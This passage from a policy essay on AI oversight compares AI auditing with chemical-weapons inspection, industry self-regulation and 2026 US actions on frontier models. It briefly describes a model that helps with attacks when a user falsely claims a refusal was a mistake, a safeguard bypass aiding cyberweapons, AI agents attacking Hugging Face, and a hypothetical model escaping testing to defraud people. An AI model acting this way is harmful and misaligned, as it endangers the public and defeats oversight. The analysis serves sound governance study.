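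These protections helped make inspections acceptable to business, and the main American chemical industry association supported ratifying the treaty. But the protections work best when inspectors know what to look for and where. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors who verify the destruction of declared weapons can miss undeclared ones, and the treaty's lists of chemicals did not include Novichok agents until 2020.

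Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention were supposed to deal with undeclared sites, but no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another country is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. American law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that threatens national security. In an AI regime, developers might never use a right to demand inspections of one another, so a neutral overseer should be able to order them itself.

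Auditors of AI developers could use managed access to check specific claims. For example, an auditor could write a program that searches a developer's training data for a forbidden type of material, run it on the developer's computers and receive only a count. To prevent the developer from changing the count, the auditor would need to control the program, just as OPCW inspectors bring their own equipment.

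Random selection would also carry over, within limits. Suppose a developer has 200 sets of training data and the auditor examines 20 chosen at random. If ten sets contain forbidden material, the auditor has about a 66% chance of choosing at least one. If only one set does, the chance is 10%. Random selection can therefore discourage widespread cheating, but it is unlikely to find a single hidden experiment.

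Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, a modern version of covering the equipment. But Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Such errors are tolerable when people can check the original documents, but managed access would prevent that.

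Auditors often don't know in advance what to look for in a new model. An inspector can test for a listed nerve agent, but there is no complete list of the ways a model might misbehave. Managed access would therefore work better for checking an agreement between rivals, such as a limit on computing power, than for a general search for dangers.

### Reporting a fault that reveals a training method

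Giving the auditor full access does not settle what the auditor may publish. Suppose the developer had trained the flawed model to reconsider whenever a user pointed out that it had wrongly refused a request. This made the model much more useful, and no rival has thought of the method. But it also taught the model to comply when a hacker falsely claimed that a refusal was a mistake. The model helped the auditor with an attack in 40 of 100 attempts before the developer's repair, and in 2 of 100 afterward. The auditor cannot explain why the model helped, or why the repair should last, without describing the method.

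Full redaction removes the whole finding, so readers see only that something is missing. Rivals learn nothing about the method, but a rival that invents something similar will get no warning of the danger. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why buyers can assume the worst when a seller withholds facts it could easily prove. That inference is weaker for a redacted finding, because the developer may have an innocent reason to withhold it, such as protecting a trade secret.

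Narrow rules on redaction make it harder for a developer to hide bad news, because they give readers more reason to be suspicious of whatever it still removes. Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of the passages in audit reports contain something damaging, and that the developer would redact 90% of the damaging passages and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 passages, it would redact 27 damaging and 42 harmless ones. Any given redaction would then have a 39% chance of hiding something damaging, not much more than the 30% the reader assumed for any passage. If narrow rules cut the redaction of harmless passages to 10%, the developer would redact the same 27 damaging passages but only seven harmless ones, and the chance would rise to 79%.

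Readers learn more if the auditor publishes its conclusion with a count of redactions. The auditor could report the 40 and the 2, say it had removed three passages about training, and add that its confidence in the repair depended on them. METR published something close to this on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks under an arrangement separate from the embedded evaluators. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times.

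METR received unusually deep access for this study, including results from unreleased models and about 15 interviews. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR kept the right to summarise its access, to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

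Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that was preparing to sell shares, and outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material it applies to.

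METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". A sceptic can give some weight to an auditor that publishes a conclusion the company it audits would probably not have chosen.

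A count of redactions can also mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Readers would learn more if an auditor listed which conclusions depended on unpublished evidence, redacted or not.

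With confidential reporting, a regulator receives the entire finding, including the training method. It could halt the release and privately ask other developers whether their models fail in the same circumstances. The public would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer, and might never learn about the fault. The American nuclear industry similarly keeps its inspectors' ratings of plants confidential. Developers might worry about leaks or about officials who favour a competitor.

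A deadline makes confidentiality easier to defend. When the US audit regulator criticises an accounting firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticisms confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. An AI regulator could set a much shorter deadline and then publish any unfixed fault but not the method, which would give the developer a strong reason to finish the repair. Without legislation, the auditor's contract would have to allow it to talk to the regulator, whatever the contract said about publication.

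A second auditor can check whether the first one reasoned correctly or agreed to too many redactions. METR (2026) did something similar for Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on criteria including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them.

A second auditor could also leak the method. If the first auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly trusting the repair, and a second would catch half of such errors, adding the second cuts the chance of a mistake to 5%. But if each auditor has a 2% chance of leaking the method, the risk of a leak rises to about 4%. The developer bears that extra risk, while the public gets most of the benefit. A second auditor that read only the three redacted passages, on the developer's computers, would probably add less risk. The public would benefit most if the overseer,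 not the developer, chose the second auditor.

| Way of reporting | What a sceptical outsider learns | What the developer risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full redaction | That something is missing | Very little | Nobody else can learn from the fault |
| Conclusion and count of redactions | The fault, the result of the repair and what depends on hidden evidence | Embarrassment, and a hint to rivals | Readers must trust one auditor |
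| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing, unless a deadline passes | A leak or misuse by officials | The public must trust the regulator |
| Second auditor | Whether another expert agrees | A leak by one more organisation | Both auditors may share a blind spot |

The developer could accept several of these measures together. The auditor would publish its conclusion and list what depended on hidden evidence, a second auditor would check the hidden passages, and a regulator would hold the full report until the repair was complete. A rival might still guess something about the training if the published result revealed that falsely claiming a refusal was a mistake defeats the safeguards. The auditor might therefore have to describe the attack only as "a form of persuasion" until the developer had repaired every affected model.

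The arrangement becomes harder to accept if the second auditor thinks the repair will fail. Publishing only the first auditor's view would mislead people, so the public would need to hear about the disagreement. The developer could then fully answer the resulting doubts about its product only by revealing the method.

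## Why companies join and what happens when they break the rules

Good terms on access and publication help only if developers sign and follow them. Under most current arrangements, a developer can refuse to join, or join and do very little, without penalty.

A safety label that nobody checks may mislead the public, because a careless company often has the most to gain from looking careful. Suppose an industry body awards a label worth $3 million a year to a careful company, which customers already trust, and $8 million to a careless one. Meeting the standard costs the careful company $1 million, because it does most of the work anyway, and would cost the careless one $10 million. If the body checks, the careful company gains $2 million by joining and the careless one would lose $2 million, so only the careful company joins. If nobody checks, the careless company can spend $1 million on paperwork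 and gain $7 million. It has more reason to join than the careful company, and customers can no longer tell the two apart.

Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of three main problems with self-regulation. The others are moral hazard, in which members do less than they agreed to because nobody monitors them, and free riding, in which companies benefit from the effort but leave the work to others.

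### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so even a careful company had reason to worry about the others. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

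The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. A company that promised to reduce waste could satisfy the code by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

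In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size making the same kind of product.

The companies in the programme tended to be large and well known, but they polluted more than others in the same line of business. They then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. This second result disappeared when King and Lenox used a stricter method that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the decade, and an association that looked only at its own members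 could easily have taken credit for the fall.

The stricter method depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this by using factors, such as the characteristics of a company's other plants, that affected whether the company joined but should not otherwise have affected a particular plant's pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% between 1988 and 2001, enough to cancel nearly four years of the industry's average progress. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in a measure of air pollution, and only in some tests, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

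The same two economists found much better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a much smaller benefit of about 0.7 accidents. The results may be better for accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Companies may follow voluntary rules when the rules also protect them.

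From 2005, members of Responsible Care had to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018). Certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a company can have even if its targets are easy to meet. Similarly, an AI auditor who only confirmed that a developer had followed its own safety policy could approve a developer whose policy required little.

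The programme may still have given companies what they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less damage to the others after the industry began regulating itself. If accidents did become rarer, investors had some reason to be reassured, but neighbours worried about toxic emissions did not.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

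American nuclear companies also depend on one another's reputations, but they built a much stricter system. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work for about two weeks and look for bad habits as well as broken equipment. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the rating to the company but does not publish it.

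*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute also revealed the ratings at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a badly run plant had to face peers who knew about it and whose own plants might close if his had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer gave companies a financial reason to improve by requiring them to belong to the institute and basing premiums partly on the ratings. If a company ignored both its peers and the insurer, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could shut its plant.

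All of this pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert cites an institute study from December 1985 that found the company's performance was still declining. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Some control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), operators had been inattentive and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem.

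In January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, criticised the company's plan for restarting the plant. His report called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, after the institute's criticism had become public (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). The NRC voted to let the plant restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, so nearly all of the cost came from keeping the plant closed.

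The institute had therefore noticed the decline at least 15 months before the shutdown, but its criticism forced out the company's president only after the NRC had closed the plant. Private pressure might have worked well elsewhere, but newspapers would be unlikely to report problems that it prevented.

Nuclear companies could accept inspection by one another because they hardly competed. Most were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. Keeping ratings confidential also helped, because a bad one would embarrass an executive in front of his peers without alarming the plant's neighbours. King and Lenox contrast this with the chemical industry, which had more companies, more competition and no federal regulator ready to act on the association's findings. They note that INPO twice shared its assessment of a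 plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The public had to take the ratings on trust. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that the institute had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. In a letter to the NRC, the institute (INPO, 1989) also objected to the regulator's use of performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on the companies running them, although it privately compared plants itself.

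There is a good argument for this secrecy, since operators will admit more mistakes to a visiting colleague if the admissions won't appear in the news. The public could also read the NRC's published inspections. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, even though the institute and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

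As with nuclear companies, a disaster at one AI developer could bring harsh rules for all of them. Unlike nuclear companies, AI developers compete for the same customers, so each would have to worry that a rival's engineer on the inspection team would learn its methods. The public would also have less information than the neighbours of a nuclear plant had, because there would be no federal regulator publishing its own findings alongside the private AI body's work.

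### British newspapers after the Leveson inquiry

British publishers could join an officially recognised regulator or one of their own, and nearly all the large ones chose their own. The choice arose from a scandal in 2011, when the public learned that people working for the *News of the World* had intercepted the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The government asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the conduct of the press. The existing body, the Press Complaints Commission, had weak powers, and the owner of the *Daily Express* had already left it.

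Leveson recommended in 2012 that newspapers continue to regulate themselves, but through a body independent of editors and politicians. A separate organisation would check that the regulator met published standards. The government set up this organisation, the Press Recognition Panel, under a royal charter.

Most large publishers argued that official recognition would threaten the freedom of the press. In 2014 they started the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which never applied for recognition. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither IPSO nor a recognised regulator. Another regulator, Impress, gained recognition in 2016, but its members were mainly small local and online publishers. Its reliance on money from a charity linked to Max Mosley, a former motor-racing official who had sued the *News of the World*, gave the large publishers another reason to distrust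 it.

Parliament had expected some publishers to stay out. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would normally have made a publisher outside the recognised system pay both sides' legal costs in cases such as libel, even if the publisher won. A member of a recognised regulator would usually have avoided paying the claimant's costs if the claimant could have used cheap arbitration instead. But no minister ever brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A milder measure, which exposed publishers outside the system to extra damages, took effect in 2015, but the large publishers still stayed out.

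Section 40 might have been strong enough to work, but it was hard to defend. A rich claimant could have threatened a local newspaper with ruinous costs over a true story. The publishers could also campaign against it in their own pages, and they had even less reason to give in once they had built IPSO. IPSO can fine a member up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures, but it did not fine anyone in its first ten years.

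The AI industry could divide in the same way. SAFA would include the leading developers, but no public body would approve it, while California's licensed verification organisations might attract mostly smaller companies that need a recommendation. The developers could not cite press freedom as a reason to avoid public recognition, but they could easily find other reasons, such as secrecy or speed. If a government wants them to join a recognised body, it should probably have a working incentive ready before they get used to a body of their own.

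### Liability protection for developers that accept oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed rewarding companies that join instead of penalising those that stay out. Ball wrote it in a personal capacity while a fellow at Fathom. A developer would be certified if it met the standards of one of several government-licensed private bodies and accepted a yearly audit. People harmed by a user's misuse of its models could then no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law covering wrongful injury.

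The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from any developer that broke the standards. It would also not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would probably have had no protection over the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

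Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to govern misuse of a technology with so many uses. Nobody can sue a telephone company over a swindler's calls. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of something as general as intelligence. Most cases also end in settlement or dismissal, so they set no precedent, and only about half of the compensation paid reaches the victims.

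One objection to this protection is that it could deny victims even partial compensation. Suppose a criminal abroad uses a model to empty a thousand people's savings accounts. If the criminal has spent the money or can't be found, the developer may be the only party able to pay. But the protection would require the victims to prove something like gross negligence, which is much harder than proving ordinary carelessness. It would also give a developer less reason to add a cheap safeguard that it knew about but the standard didn't require.

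A defender of the proposal could reply that an audit can prevent the theft, while a lawsuit can only follow it. The certificate is also supposed to require more care than the law does. Adverse selection might even help, because the developers that expect the most lawsuits would gain the most from joining, and the public should most want an auditor to inspect them.

That reply is convincing only if the audits are strict. If they are lax, the riskiest developers will still join, and the public will have given up its right to sue and got nothing in return. Under Ball's plan, each developer would choose its own private regulator, so it would be tempted to pick a lenient one. To counter this, he would let the government revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. That would give developers a reason to avoid regulators known to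 be lenient. But a careful developer could lose its protection because of a rival's disaster, and officials might hesitate to punish several major companies at once, much as prosecutors seem to have hesitated over KPMG.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. In one, the full protection could apply only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In another, that presumption would replace the full protection in every case. This second version looks like the best of these compromises. It would help developers less, and Ball thinks some might decline it, but victims of ordinary carelessness could still win.

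Other incentives would not affect victims' rights. A government could buy AI services only from developers that accept oversight. US agencies generally set a similar condition for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a security review that uses accredited outside assessors. This would matter most to companies with large government contracts and very little to those that sell mainly to consumers. An agency that relied on a particular model might also be slow to stop using it after a bad audit.

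Insurers could require AI developers to accept oversight, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with plant operators. But federal rules require nuclear operators to carry insurance, while a rich AI developer could decide to bear its own losses. Access to the market is the strongest inducement. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA, for example, has to leave the business. Large cloud companies could try something similar by refusing to host uncertified models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models, so a small developer would reasonably suspect them of using safety to exclude a competitor. Otherwise, only a government can close the market to companies that refuse oversight.

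### The White House Accord, clause by clause

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which gave them no legal protection and stated no penalty. The one-page accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes four layers of controls and audits. The table summarises these layers from a legal commentary by Mondaq. Its last column gives a pessimistic reading of what the wording would allow.

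| Layer | What the company should do | What it could do and still claim to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | Choose its own threshold for acting on what it finds |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Have the team report to the executive in charge of the release |
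| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with an independent organisation that assesses the controls and monitoring | Pick a lenient auditor, limit its access and keep the report private |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee both sets of reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Accept management's assurance that a problem is fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Under the final part of the text, the government might eventually turn the four steps into law.

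The layers are sensible, and banks and listed companies already use a similar structure. If executives ignore a warning, the auditor can report to the independent directors. But the directors have no specific duty to stop a release, and the auditor has no right to tell the public if the directors let it go ahead. No government agency supervises the arrangement. Sceptical outsiders and rivals deciding whether to match the effort would have to rely on each company's own account of its audit.

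The Accord might still be partly enforceable, however. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly made these promises and broke them, because federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC has used this power against Facebook, which it accused of breaking its privacy promises. It obtained an order against the company in 2012 and collected a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violations of that order.

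Seven years passed between Facebook's order and its penalty, partly because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it. A case over the Accord would also be harder to prove because its promises are vaguer. Investigators could check what Facebook had told users about who could see their information, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that an AI developer's controls were not "robust".

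The Cato Institute complains that the Accord sets no limits on how the government may punish a company that falls short, and doesn't make clear whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Cato's example of what officials might use instead of a fine is the export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that can't predict the consequences of admitting a fault has a reason to keep its audit reports as bland as possible.

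There is little compliance to measure yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators, but both had promised to do so before they signed, so the Accord may not have changed what they did. The signatories have promised minimum internal standards for January. If they publish these in enough detail, outsiders will at least have something specific to check.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

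Earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

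In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

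The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The lowest average, about 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but it doesn't match the scores for individual companies.) Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights and a good security reason not to explain how, so many companies were probably doing more than they had published. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, was inflated because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

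People found it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word, even with the evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the answers before the whole team discussed them. The commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, could mean many different things. Wang and colleagues recommended making future promises precise, suited to each company's business and verifiable by the public.

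The Accord only partly improves on the first and third of these. It specifies who inside a company should check what, and adds an outside auditor. But the 2023 companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, while the Accord does not require anyone to publish an audit, so researchers who wanted to repeat the exercise might have even less information.

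Companies' own safety policies have similar weaknesses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the strongest promise any of the 12 had made on each point would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting promises their competitors have already made. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and some had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

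These policies can now have legal consequences. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. This makes a broken promise more serious than it is under the Accord, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and a company whose policy says it "may consider" a pause can't easily violate that policy by continuing. The fine is also small for the companies it covers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million and so take in more than $1 million a day.

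## The government as enforcer and as a source of distrust

A private overseer can expel a company that breaks its rules, but the company can go on selling its models. A government can fine the company, demand its records or forbid a release, whether or not the company agreed to cooperate. Meta stayed out of the EU's Code of Practice, for example, but it couldn't opt out of the AI Act. Developers also benefit from government enforcement, because a rival can leave a voluntary body it dislikes but has to obey a statute until it persuades the legislature to change the law.

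Backing from an elected government also helps answer the charge that AI companies regulate themselves. Voters can remove politicians who misjudge how much danger the public should accept in return for better models, but they can't remove a developer's directors. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that even FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, works only because it has the backing of the SEC and nearly a century of securities law. They cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that backing, and expects an AI version without it to be weaker.

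This case for the state assumes that officials apply the rules evenly and don't change them without warning. A developer has to consider whether officials might spare a company they like, punish one they dislike, or drop a policy after a few phone calls. In 2026 the US government gave developers and the public reason to worry about all three.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the government had moved to stop using Anthropic's products. EFF, a digital-rights group, called this retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The administration defended the measure as a lawful way to protect national security. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked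 the wider ban in March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026), but MeriTalk reports that an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the government an early look at its next model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, ordering it to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone.

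According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

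Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal theory but the facts were murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful about the law. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company confidentially and immediately. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered every foreign national. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything, because a user who sends a question to a model receives only an answer, not the model itself.

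In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that safeguards were adequate for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

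Officials may have been honestly alarmed, believing a serious demonstration, using the quickest legal tool they had, and relaxing once they were satisfied. They could also have been acting on a grudge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Commerce had published no standard for comparing Fable with its competitors, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was true, and an official who had acted in good faith couldn't have proved it.

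OpenAI also came under pressure and made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's demands excessive. The pressure on Anthropic's main rival is evidence against the theory that officials were acting on a grudge. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and a company can't challenge a request in court. After 12 June, any developer considering refusing a request would have known what might follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that both sets of restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, so a third developer couldn't learn from either case how to avoid the same treatment.

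### The unpublished framework and the stalled order

The June order was a second attempt. The White House had invited executives to watch Trump sign an earlier version on 21 May, but he withdrew it a few hours before the ceremony. The draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, if developers agreed, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump said he disliked parts of it and worried about harming American companies in their competition with China (CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had changed his mind. Musk and Meta denied this, saying the conversations took place after the decision (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

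*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) contrasted this with the Food and Drug Administration, whose legitimacy depends on keeping its approval rules even when they inconvenience drug companies. Even if no call affected the decision, a smaller developer could reasonably conclude that the heads of the largest companies had access to the president on the morning of a decision that it lacked.

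Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the June version as a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told him that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk.

In early August the White House showed leading developers the testing framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its terms, citing people familiar with the briefing. A developer could submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covered closed models that were "state-of-the-art" and posed a national-security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either term. The order had already allowed officials to classify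 the tests for deciding which models were covered, and had left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed test of a model's hacking skills could teach people to hack, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepted that officials should withhold such details but saw no reason to hide the definitions and criteria. Londoño also argued that the secrecy hurts the government whatever it decides, since people may attribute an approval to cronyism and a refusal to politics. A secret test could still catch a dangerous model, but it would do little for public confidence, which is a large part of the reason for testing.

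The administration considered a more permanent arrangement. Claims Journal reported in July that Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, after companies complained about improvised decisions. It was unclear who would pay for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order then circulated inside the government but stalled. Even if signed, the order might not have given developers much certainty, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. FINRA's power over brokers, by contrast, comes from an act of Congress.

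In October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Justice Department set up a task force to work with it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), federal prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before opening an investigation or seeking charges in a matter involving AI. This could prevent two offices from making contradictory demands on a company, but it could also warn political appointees early about a case against a developer the president likes.

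### "Presidential regulation" and its defenders

Meyer and Sitaraman described this style of government in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), before most of these events. They use the term for rules that a president imposes directly on the economy, without going through Congress or the usual agency procedures. Presidents can do this because Congress has given them broad powers over trade, security and emergencies. Courts also review a president's decisions less strictly than an agency's, and a president doesn't have to publish a draft and answer comments on it. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the results are "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

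Their examples come from both the Biden administration and Trump's first term, so the problem isn't limited to one president. They expect the practice to spread because Congress is often deadlocked and courts have become more willing to strike down ambitious agency rules. The June letter doesn't fit their definition perfectly, since the Commerce Department sent it under a statute that the department administers. But it had the same practical features, including a single recipient, no public comment and a national security justification that judges hesitate to question.

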